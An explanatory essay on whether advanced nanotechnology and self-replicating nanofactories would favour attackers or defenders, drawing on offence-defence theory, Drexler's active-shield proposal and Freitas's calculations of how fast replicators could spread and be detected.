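# Would advanced nanotechnology favour attackers or defenders, and what would that mean for developing it with AI?

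## What advanced nanotechnology would be, and what it means to favour attack or defence

Advanced nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machinery a few billionths of a metre across would build a wide range of high-performance products molecule by molecule, cheaply, quickly and in bulk. Nobody has built such machinery, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can. The idea has still worried people who think about war and security, because a technology that made most products cheaply would also make weapons cheaply, although it would do the same for defences against them. Whether attackers or defenders would gain more depends partly on physics and partly on what counts as a gain.

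### Today's nanotechnology and the disputed kind

The word "nanotechnology" already has an official, much more modest meaning. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026) defines it as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions between about 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Many products meet this definition, including quantum dots that give screens purer colours, coatings that keep barnacles off ships, transparent sunscreen, golf balls containing graphene, and chips with hundreds of billions of transistors. The National Science Foundation also counts mRNA vaccines as nanotechnology.

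None of these is made by a general-purpose machine that a user could program to build objects molecule by molecule. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, uses that capability to distinguish advanced nanotechnology from other kinds. Carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes count as nanotechnology, but they do not allow programmable manufacture of objects large enough to handle. Eric Drexler, the engineer who originated the more ambitious idea, complains in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the word meant his version in the 1990s, until others took it over to fund research on nanomaterials. He has a stake in the matter, but the meaning did change, and this still causes confusion.

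### How atomically precise manufacturing would work

The most fully described form of the disputed nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which machines position molecules to build products with every atom in its planned place.

Advanced nanotechnology would build products through ordinary chemistry, with machines controlling where the bonding happens. A machine would hold a small reactive molecule, bring it to within about a tenth of a nanometre (roughly the width of an atom) of the right spot on a half-built product, and let the two bond. It would not pick up single atoms with tiny fingers, a picture that Drexler blames for a pointless controversy a generation ago. Heat is a key worry because it makes everything at this scale jitter. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, therefore favours stiff parts, arranged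 so that a component would have to cross an energy barrier of typically more than 50 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* to slip into an unwanted state, where *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is the natural unit of thermal energy at a given temperature. The odds of a random jolt that large go roughly as e<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

One such machine would be useless for making anything a person could hold, so Phoenix's design in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) uses a great many small fabricators working at once. Ben Snodin calculates in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* that a cubic centimetre could hold a trillion assembly systems, each a thousandth of a millimetre across. They could also work fast, because a stiff part that moves a very short distance can repeat the movement very often. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler puts the rate above a million operations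 per second for each device.

Larger machines would then join the pieces, a process engineers call convergent assembly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one scheme in which each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres wide, eight blocks make one block of twice the width, eight of those make the next size up, and so on. Nineteen rounds produce a cube about ten centimetres wide, containing some 10<sup>17</sup> of the original blocks. Drexler's desktop design has ten stages, with bigger machines working at lower frequencies as the parts grow.

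A plant of this sort is called a nanofactory, and it could make the parts for another nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle estimate that Drexler's design, which weighs about a kilogram, could copy itself in roughly an hour if it can make all its own components. Much of the argument about security depends on this ability to copy itself, because a state or group with one plant and enough raw material could soon have a thousand.

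A nanofactory is a fixed installation, unlike a machine that could breed in the wild. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which promotes one version of the design, it would need a supply of simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane, plus electric power and cooling. Without these it would stop. A replicator is any machine that copies itself, and a *free-living* replicator would do so using materials and energy it found in the environment. Only a free-living replicator could produce "grey goo", the runaway consumption of living matter that specialists call ecophagy. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident and that somebody would have to design for it.

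Part of the confusion comes from Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described small mobile "assemblers", whereas his later work describes factories. He considers the later analysis more certain. An objection to mobile assemblers may therefore not apply to factories, and evidence that the factories would work does little to show that anything could survive outside them.

### Three grades of APM

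People use "APM" loosely, so Snodin splits it into three grades:

- **Core APM** is a system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products.
- **Complex APM** has very stiff components, operates in a vacuum, performs many operations per second and feeds its output to progressively larger assemblers, so that products can reach a metre and more. Its machines and products need only be *mostly* atomically precise.
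- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product in three days or less.

Only core APM has a natural example. The ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every living cell, joins amino acids one at a time, in an order specified by a strand of RNA, into a chain with a definite atomic structure. Drexler points out that it performs each of the basic operations that APM would require. But it does so in water, with flexible parts, and it makes only protein chains. Nothing in nature shows that stiff machinery in a vacuum chamber can make laptops. Some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes, which hints at how fast APM might be, though a bacterium as a whole is not atomically precise.

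Snodin deliberately set the thresholds for the third grade low. Drexler, the technology's originator, expects $1 per kilogram and three hours, and the thresholds allow a thousand times that cost and twenty-four times that time. A thousand dollars per kilogram would be far too expensive for steel, but it is roughly what a good laptop costs now. Such a plant would be important because of the range and quality of its products, which could include more plants.

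"Advanced nanotechnology" is broader than APM and includes any nanoscale machinery with about the manufacturing power of the third grade, however it works. Snodin guesses that if the technology existed in 2040, there would be roughly an 80% chance that it would not look like complex APM. This has limited bearing on attack and defence, because most of the dangers he lists come from powerful, flexible manufacturing, whatever the mechanism. The weapons could be of ordinary size and even of familiar kinds. Among his main scenarios, only grey goo requires the product itself to be a nanoscale machine.

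### Four measures of the balance

The offence-defence balance is an idea from strategic studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, while *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, defines it by the investment each side needs to win. The second definition is more useful because it suggests calculating how much attackers must invest to succeed, compared with how much defenders must invest to stop them. A technology is offence-dominant if attackers usually succeed at comparable effort, and defence-dominant if defenders usually do.

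The first measure is thus *relative cost*. If an attacker has to spend three dollars for every dollar of defence, the ratio is 3:1 and defence is the better buy. At 1:2, attack is the better buy. The ratio depends on the opponents and on what the attacker wants. A recent essay, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, illustrates this with invented countries. A mountainous country might hold half its territory at 3:1 but manage only 1:1 against an enemy who wants all of it, because it has too few people to cover the whole. The ratio also depends on who attacks whom. Suppose the ratio is 3:1 when country A attacks B, but 1:6 when B attacks A. The essay multiplies the two (3 × 1/6 = 1/2) and concludes that, because the result is below one, both countries have reason to prefer attack, even though A's attacks are expensive.

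Actual ratios are hard to find. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million. Even a good ratio doesn't protect a defender who invests nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that enough investment always gives an attacker the advantage over such a defender.

*The gain from striking first* is a separate matter, and depends largely on whether each side's weapons can survive an attack. If the weapons are exposed and easy to destroy, each side has to fear losing them, and in a crisis the safest course may be to use them before they are destroyed. Waiting carries little risk when the weapons are hidden or well protected, a condition strategists call crisis stability. It can hold even where weapons are cheap and defences are ineffective.

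A third measure, *the damage one attacker can do*, matters when there are many possible attackers and one success is too many. Averages mislead here because even if a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Society can tolerate a broken window, but if the one success kills a million people, the defence has failed, whatever the cost ratio was.

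The balance also depends on *the time defenders need to respond*, which self-copying machinery makes unusually important. A kilogram of machinery that just meets Snodin's threshold and makes only more of itself would double every three days, reaching about 25 kilograms in two weeks, a tonne in a month and a thousand tonnes in two months. With the one-hour copying time for Drexler's design, it would reach a tonne in ten hours and a thousand tonnes in twenty. Shortages of feedstock, power and cooling would eventually slow growth in both cases. The defender's machinery could double as well, but at three days per doubling, the side that started a month earlier would have about a thousand times as much.

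Whether nuclear weapons favour offence depends on which of these measures is used. No affordable shield stops a large missile attack, so the attacker has a large cost advantage. One warhead can destroy a city, and the warning time for a missile is half an hour or less. Yet a state gains little by striking first while the victim's submarines survive to retaliate, and on that measure the situation resembles one in which defence is strong.

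Lohn finds the same range of meanings in cyber conflict and adds others, such as how far a weak state can coerce a strong one without attacking it. He doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, and suggests asking instead whether a new technology shifts conditions towards attack or defence. For a technology that does not exist, this is about the most anyone could establish, though even the direction of the shift may depend on the measure used.

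### Three contests

It may also differ from one conflict to the next. Discussions of nanotechnology run together at least three.

The first sets free-living replicators against the living world. The attacker is a population of machines, and the defenders are whoever can detect and destroy it before it spreads too far, so response time matters most. Drexler proposes an "active shield", an automated defence that could not itself be used to attack.

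The second contest is between states, where cost and the advantage of striking first matter most. Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that nations might race to arm themselves with the products of APM, or that one might use force to keep another from acquiring it. Snodin thinks it very plausible that states would replace their nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that were more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation, but also finds the opposite outcome very plausible.

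In the third contest, small groups or single individuals attack the society around them, and the main measure is how much damage one attacker can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. Widely available nanofactories could create the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* warns of a widespread ability to produce things as destructive as nuclear weapons. Whether that happened would depend much more on who had access to nanofactories and what those nanofactories were allowed to make than on how armies compared.

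These contests overlap. A government could release replicators, for instance, and Snodin lists grey goo under state weapons. But the contests have different attackers and defenders, and the same device can help the defender in one and the attacker in another.

Suppose nanofactories made sensors, air filters and sealed buildings so cheap that a country could protect everybody in it from anything small and airborne. That would clearly help defenders against replicators and against a small group with a pathogen, but between states it could favour attackers. A government that had avoided using a self-spreading weapon for fear of infecting its own people would lose its best reason for restraint. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives a similar example, in which a country fortifies its borders against invasion and a neighbour that had feared the spread of its own biological weapons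 becomes free to use them. The countries and ratios are made up, and the essay acknowledges that something as simple as an alliance might remove the danger, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it would happen.

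## Strategic theory: what favours the defender and what favours the attacker

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that replicating weapons could be the most destructive ever made, but he also argued that a defender who prepared for them could win. That argument depends on several conditions, most of which he states.

### Drexler's case for the defender

Drexler gives examples of successful defence ranging from immune systems to human institutions, and asks why any of them should have failed. Attacker and defender are much alike in each case. Evolution shapes both germs and immune systems, and human minds direct both armies in a war. But the defender also has the advantages of home ground: prepared positions, detailed local knowledge, stockpiled resources and plenty of allies. None of these depends much on the technology, so Drexler expects defenders to keep them when the weapons are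 replicators.

Nanotechnology would add to the defender's advantages. A defender with self-copying factories could produce huge amounts of defensive hardware. If it also had automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than human engineers, it could do a million years of design work in one year. Drexler thinks this might be enough to build a reliable shield against every physically possible threat.

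His clearest example of an active shield is a defence against missiles rather than nanomachines. Automated weapons in orbit would fire only when they detected something like a thousand missiles launched at once. Their owner could not use them to blockade space, because a few rockets carrying a rival's equipment would not set them off. The builders could also make the system unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, so that it protected both. No general would command it from day to day, and other countries could inspect its designs, components and production. Like a mountain range between two countries, it would give each some protection without threatening either.

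Drexler proposes the shield partly because he expects the alternatives to fail. He thinks a worldwide ban would not work, since biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps with no natural stopping point, and inspectors cannot find microscopic weapons as they can find reactors. He also doubts that a balance of power would hold. A country could once lag several years behind its rivals and stay roughly level with them, but with fast replicators a lag of one day could be fatal. Even if rivals were exactly equal, each would fear the other and could save itself by attacking first. He therefore wants the leading democracies to confine early assemblers to sealed laboratories, limit what the assemblers can make, keep the details secret, and use the time to develop shields.

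### Who prepares first

All this requires the right side to be ahead, because if a one-day lag can be fatal, it can be fatal to a defender too. Drexler admits that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with replicating assemblers would be hard to predict. He avoids this problem by assuming that the leader will gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and use it to stop anyone from catching up. The shield then has to stop only what an attacker can gather in secret inside the protected territory, much as a police force does. At most, this shows that defence would be strong for a power that had already won, which is a weaker claim than that the technology favours defence.

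His two chapters are also in tension. In one, the leader prevents its rivals from catching up, while in the other it reassures them by not threatening any government's control over its own territory, so that they see no advantage in attacking. But a government might well feel threatened if a rival forbade it to build what the rival had already built, and a shield designed to find secret workshops would have to search inside that government's borders.

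Later supporters of the idea have tried to do without a single leader. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* proposes a "multipolar" shield, in which many parties own the components, each component watches the others, and the rest combine to overpower any that goes rogue. The parties would agree on the rules, test them and deploy at the same time. The institute, a non-profit that supports work on nanotechnology, wants somebody to build such a shield but concedes that there are major risks. One side might deploy early, and fear of this could lead another to strike first, a problem for which the institute has no simple answer. It also has a "great fear" that an active shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

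### Whether anyone could tell a shield from a weapon

A shield reassures other countries only if they can see that it is not a weapon. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether defensive equipment can be told apart from offensive equipment. If it can, peaceful states can recognise one another, would-be aggressors reveal themselves when they buy offensive weapons, and governments can agree to ban those weapons. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

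| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure at once |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but other states get a warning | Doubly stable |

Drexler wants to reach the bottom right-hand corner. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars tried to get there too, and spent much of their time arguing over which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, since the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis is more optimistic about the extreme cases. Something that cannot move, such as a fort or a warning system, can keep an enemy out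 but cannot occupy its land. Equipment with limited mobility is ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973 because they covered the battlefield.

By this standard, air filters, sealed buildings and fixed sensors would be plainly defensive. A swarm of mobile machines that hunted and destroyed other machines would not be, at least until someone proved that its owner could not reprogram it. The nanofactory is the hardest case, because the same plant might make filters one week and munitions the next. Jervis expects peaceful states to get a warning, because acquiring offensive weapons almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise. A plant that could re-equip an army in a few days would remove most of that warning.

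Even plainly defensive equipment can help an aggressor. Jervis cites Churchill's report that the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise France could not get in and would begin to feel differently about their foreign policies. Nuclear deterrence is a clearer example, because a state that found a way to protect its own cities could threaten others without fear of retaliation. Jervis therefore classes the defence of cities against missiles as offensive. Drexler proposes protecting both sides, which would remove the one-sided advantage. But it would also remove the threat of retaliation that had kept the peace, and the side with the stronger army might then think it could win a war.

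A shield against nanoweapons would also have to monitor much more than missile launches. Nuclear monitoring leaves most people alone because, as the Foresight Institute points out, few have any private reason to trade in uranium. Monitors looking for hostile nanotechnology would have to examine molecular processes in small buildings full of general-purpose equipment, perhaps including people's homes. The institute hopes to protect privacy with encrypted monitoring, which would reveal nothing until it detected signs of danger that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

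Whoever could deploy such a system could also deploy one without the limits, as happened in the institute's own example. The US National Security Agency had a prototype called ThinThread, which would have decrypted data about a person only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to a serious crime. The agency instead chose a programme without those protections.

### Mistakes

A shield fast enough to stop replicators might have to act before anyone could check that an attack was real. A critic writing for the website Nanotechnology Now argues that a launch would have to be immediate to be effective, and that a mistaken launch would kill millions. Letting a computer decide would save time but would expose everyone to computer error or malevolent intent. In 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles that did not exist. Luckily, the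 officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, ignored the warning.

Drexler's orbital shield would not have reacted to the false report either, because the report was of five missiles rather than a thousand. But an attacker can exploit a high threshold by staying below it. This might be bearable with missiles, since a small attack does limited, though terrible, damage, but not with replicators, because a few survivors could grow back into a large population. A shield against replicators would therefore have to react to small signs, which are also the easiest to misread.

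Suppose, for illustration, that the shield inspects a trillion harmless specks a day and misjudges one in a billion. It would attack a thousand harmless things every day. These errors would matter little if each attack destroyed only a speck of dust, but they would be disastrous if it destroyed a city district. The critic has in mind a shield armed with weapons of mass destruction, while Drexler compares his to an immune system. The objection is much weaker against a shield that responds locally and in proportion, though immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect.

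### What the attacker has

The defender has the advantage of home ground, but the attacker chooses when and where to strike, so the defender has to be ready everywhere all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. Allied deception made the German army spread its forces over many plausible landing places, while the Allies concentrated theirs on five beaches. The Allies still suffered several times the defenders' casualties, because landing from the sea is so difficult. France had faced the same problem as a defender four years earlier. It had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap.

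With nanotechnology, a defender could have gaps in its knowledge as well as on the ground. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A technology that could make many kinds of new machines would be a good source of surprises. If designing a weapon involved only 200 yes-or-no choices, there would be 2<sup>200</sup> possible designs, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>. Most would not work, but no defender could check them all, even with a million years of engineering.

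This makes Drexler's shield against every physically possible threat look too ambitious, at least if the defender has to foresee each threat separately. But a shield could instead detect what dangerous machines have in common, such as the materials they must consume and the heat they must give off to multiply. Freitas looks for the defender's advantage in these shared features. Detecting them would help more against replicators than against weapons that a factory had already built and that did not need to multiply.

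### What happens when both sides build more

Cheap production would help both attackers and defenders, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the two effects generally do not cancel out. They model a conflict with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. They then increase both investments, keeping their ratio fixed, and examine how *F* changes. People who say that the balance is 3:1 usually assume that only the ratio matters, so that $6 million of attack against $2 million of defence has the same result as $3 million against $1 million.

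Their first model is of an invasion. In their example, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, each point has room for at most one unit of force, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 units at the point of attack. The attacker uses up 0.2 units to overcome this, and the other 0.8 get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, this falls to 0.8, and with five, nothing gets through. Growth helps the attacker at first because the defender is spread thinly, but the border's length is fixed, so the defender eventually has enough force to hold every point.

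Software has the same pattern. As an illustration, suppose that a system has 100 weaknesses and that each side, searching independently, finds any given one with probability *p*. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the weaknesses that it has found and the defender has missed. The expected number is 100*p*(1 − *p*):

| Chance that each side finds a given weakness | Weaknesses the attacker can use |
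|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

When attacker and defender both search a little for weaknesses, the attacker gains, because the two rarely find the same ones. Once both have searched thoroughly, the defender has repaired nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The defender does even better if both sides tend to find the same weaknesses, as they might with similar automated tools, and worse if new weaknesses keep appearing.

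Even if both sides find 99% of the weaknesses, the attacker can still expect about one usable weakness, which is too many if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

Missile defence is different because the defender has no fixed list of gaps to close. Every new missile is another chance for the defence to fail. Suppose a defence lets through 5% of missiles, whatever the size of the attack. If the attacker fires 100, five hit. If both sides buy a hundred times as much, the attacker fires 10,000 and 500 hit, so the defender suffers a hundred times the damage.

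Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for this case also suggests that the defender can make up for imperfect interceptors by building more of them. The expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>, where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits the target. The 5% leak corresponds to one interceptor per missile with *P* = 0.95 and *Q* = 1. With three interceptors per missile, the leak falls to 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000, so about one missile in an attack of 10,000 would hit. But this assumes that interceptors miss independently, and a missile that evades one may evade all three.

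### Which model cheap mass production resembles

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders eventually gain the advantage when four conditions hold. First, an attack must fail wherever the defender has full coverage. Second, the defender must be able to afford full coverage everywhere. Third, if the defender spends less than that, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed only if it succeeds in at least one place. For nanotechnology, the second condition is the doubtful one.

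Cheap mass production would make it affordable to cover a fixed area. Somebody defending the living world against free-living replicators could use abundant machinery to fill air, soil and water with sensors. This resembles the invasion model because the space, although vast, does not grow. Two states that use their factories to make munitions are closer to the missile model, because neither runs out of room for more munitions. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They are a little more hopeful about swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers in turn. They consider eventual saturation plausible for swarms, but far from certain.

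New designs could weaken the hopeful case. Suppose that novel products raise the number of weaknesses from 100 to 10,000 while each side still finds only 100. The chance that the defender has found any particular weakness drops to 1%, so the attacker can use, on average, 99 of the 100 it finds. The defender benefits from growth only if the number of weaknesses it finds grows faster than the total.

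In all these models, the attacker benefits if both sides build more in the early stages, when coverage is thin. A defender might get through this period quickly. Raising the chance of finding each weakness from 10% to 90% takes a ninefold increase in effort, or a little over three doublings. If searching power grew in step with machinery, that would take about ten days for machinery that copies itself every three days. But ten days is long enough to start a war, and the calculation assumes that neither side has a head start. Cheap mass production therefore looks more like the missile model at the beginning of an arms race between states. It could later look more like the invasion model if the defender survived long enough to fill the space and attackers did not keep opening new ones.

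### Whether a technology has a balance at all

These answers vary so much from case to case that some writers object to asking whether a technology favours attack or defence. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann were already replying to critics who thought the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They defined it as a cost ratio for taking territory. Van Evera, another defender of the theory, includes military, diplomatic and political factors in the balance. He also thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence, so by "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual. Much of the apparent disagreement about nanotechnology could come from some people using the phrase in his sense and others using it literally.

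A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct renewed the objection, against people who hope to make AI and biotechnology safe mainly by speeding up defensive inventions. It argues that technologies do not necessarily have a built-in offence-defence balance, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from innovation. Partial improvements in defence can backfire. A country that makes a limited invasion harder might lead its enemy to attempt total conquest instead, if the stronger defences do not cover the whole territory. Stockpiling defensive equipment might frighten a third country into arming for attack.

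The essay also tries to combine separate conflicts into one figure. If a country has a balance of 3:1 in one conflict and 1:50 in another, the geometric mean is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, which favours attack overall. The essay treats the best way to combine them as an open question, and averaging seems hard to justify because a single lost war can be fatal.

Much of this objection is compatible with the theory it criticises. Garfinkel and Dafoe already define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, and add that it changes with the amount each side spends. The Course Correct also expects some defensive technologies to be very promising, especially in biology, if people choose and deploy them carefully. The objection does rule out an unqualified claim that nanotechnology favours defence, or attack. It doesn't rule out Drexler's argument as a claim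 about a well-prepared leader facing small, secret opponents, though he admits that the argument hardly applies to two equal states.

The weaker idea that a technology can make attack or defence easier across many conflicts also survives. Machine guns and barbed wire made defence easier before the First World War, but most governments believed that attack had a big advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise. In Jervis's view, the Europe of that time could have been the safest of his four worlds if its leaders had understood their weapons. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that "offensive realists", who expect states to seek power over one another, think it hopeless to infer a state's intentions from the weapons it chooses. If they are right, governments could misjudge one another even when they judge the technology correctly.

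## Physical calculations: could defenders stop self-replicating machines?

To stop free-living replicators, a defender has to find and destroy them faster than they multiply. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast they could physically multiply. Freitas concluded that, in every case he examined, vigilant monitoring would detect the replicators early enough for a defence to work. His calculations support this conclusion much better in some cases than in others.

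### Doubling, dispersal and scarce elements

Freitas starts with a machine limited only by its own working speed. He estimates that the smallest machine able to forage and copy itself would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms, roughly as much as the smallest living cell. With arms that each place a million molecules a second, it would need at least about 100 seconds to build a copy.

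Everything alive on Earth weighs about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. If the machines consisted mostly of carbon, living matter could supply at most 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of them. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms, so reaching that mass would take log<sub>2</sub>(1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> / 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>), or about 109 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, that is about three hours. Freitas's formula gives a little over two hours because he assumes that the parts of an unfinished machine start work at once. He doubts that the machines could replicate much faster. Quicker arms would run hotter, and heat causes errors. A tiny force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature would do so 16% of the time at about 730°C.

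Living matter is the obvious target for self-replicating machines because it supplies both carbon and fuel. Rock contains about a thousandth as much carbon by weight and very little usable energy.

The three-hour figure leaves out travel time. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread from one place to every part of the Earth. A hundred evenly spaced starting points would cut this to about three days, because the time falls with the square root of the number of starting points. Distance therefore protects much better against an accident in one laboratory than against a deliberate release in many places.

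The machines might also run short of an ingredient. One of the published component designs that Freitas uses as a guide is 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body, which he takes as typical of living matter, is only 0.2% sulphur. A replicator with that composition might take 41 times as long to copy itself, or about five days instead of three hours. A shortage of iron slows the growth of algae in the open ocean in the same way. But a designer could probably choose materials that were easier to find, so a defender shouldn't count on this delay.

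### Waste heat

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas considers replicators that have already converted half of the living world and are about to double for the last time. He asks how quickly they could complete that doubling without warming the Earth beyond a chosen temperature.

The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the rate is 2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *T*<sup>4</sup> watts, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, enough to hold the model Earth at 281 K, or 8°C. At 285 K, the Earth would radiate about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more than it received from the Sun. Replicators could therefore give off about 10<sup>16</sup> watts of heat if the warming is to stay near 4°C, which is about a thousand times as much power as humanity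 was generating when he wrote.

Freitas then assumes that the machines release 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram, about five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. He multiplies this by the mass of all living things to get 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The last doubling therefore takes

(5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules) / (10<sup>16</sup> watts) = 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would run hotter and be easier to see. Once the Earth's surface reached the boiling point of water, they would also start to destroy their own food.

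The answer depends almost entirely on the 100 MJ, as Freitas's own results show when converted from seconds:

| Heat released per kilogram | Last doubling if the Earth warms by 4°C | Last doubling if it reaches 27°C | Last doubling if it reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

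Both ends of this range come from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. He estimated 100 MJ for ordinary chemical steps in machinery not designed to save energy, and thought 0.1 MJ might be possible if nearly every step were reversible. Freitas replies that no known design comes close to the lower figure, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would need complicated and wasteful chemistry. Photosynthesis, despite its long evolution, still uses about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon it fixes. This is a good reason to expect early replicators to give off a lot of heat. But it is a judgement about likely designs, and a defender who relied on it would be assuming that the attacker's machines were inefficient.

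Even at 100 MJ per kilogram, the 20-month estimate looks too long. Drexler's figure is for each kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applies it to each kilogram of living matter. At most 23% of that matter could become machinery, and half of the machinery would exist before the last doubling began. Counting only the machines built during that doubling reduces the heat to about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules and the time to a little over two months. The fuel supply gives a similar estimate, since half of the living world contains only about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules of chemical energy.

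Heat would slow the earlier doublings too. Suppose that each copy takes 100 seconds when heat is no obstacle, and that the Earth may warm to 27°C. Freitas finds that heat becomes the limit when the replicators weigh about 0.001% as much as all living things. They would reach that weight in under three hours. The last 17 doublings would then take seven months on his figures, or a little under one month on the corrected figures. The defender's best chance is that fast replicators would already be giving off an enormous amount of heat while nearly all living things were still intact.

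All this assumes that the heat stays near the surface. Burning the whole living world would release about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. If that heat spread evenly through the oceans and the top kilometre of land, it would warm them by a hundredth of a degree. If it stayed in the machines and the matter they were eating, it would heat them by 5,000 degrees. Freitas argues that the real outcome would be much closer to the second case, because even a centimetre of still air is a good insulator. Peter McCluskey (2000), writing on an internet mailing list soon after the paper appeared, disagreed. He thought that replicators need not release their heat in a way that limited them. Freitas himself called the estimates crude and left the mixing of the air for others to study.

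### Finding them in time

Freitas recommends that satellites monitor the Earth's whole surface in infrared light, to measure how much living matter there is and to find hot spots that grow quickly. The proposal started an argument on another mailing list. Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. But he objected that a global defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that replicators could have destroyed the world ten times over before it was ready. Robert Bradbury (2000) disagreed strongly, because existing sensors could find very small hot spots. One participant answered that temperature readings would miss some of Freitas's own cases, such as one in which the replicators spread out widely before multiplying.

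Bradbury was probably right that detection does not have to wait for nanotechnology. But a satellite can't destroy what it finds, and Finney's objection still applies to the machines that would have to destroy it.

Some replicators would be hard to see from orbit. Freitas considers machines that multiply on the seabed, using carbon from the water and from methane deposits, before they attack life on land. He calculates that they would warm the bottom 100 metres of water by a detectable 1°C when they weighed only about 20,000 tonnes and had used less than a billionth of the available carbon. But his calculation assumes still water. The replicators would then be giving off 0.005 watts per square metre, and by his own figure, ten times as much heat already flows out of the Earth's interior. In still water, that heat would make the bottom of the 100-metre layer 10°C warmer than the top. The real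 difference is far smaller because moving water carries the heat away. Thermometers would therefore detect the replicators much later than he suggests, if at all.

Taking samples would work better. By the time the machines together weighed 20,000 tonnes, every square metre of seabed would hold about 20 million of them, roughly the number of natural cells of similar size in the millimetre of water just above it.

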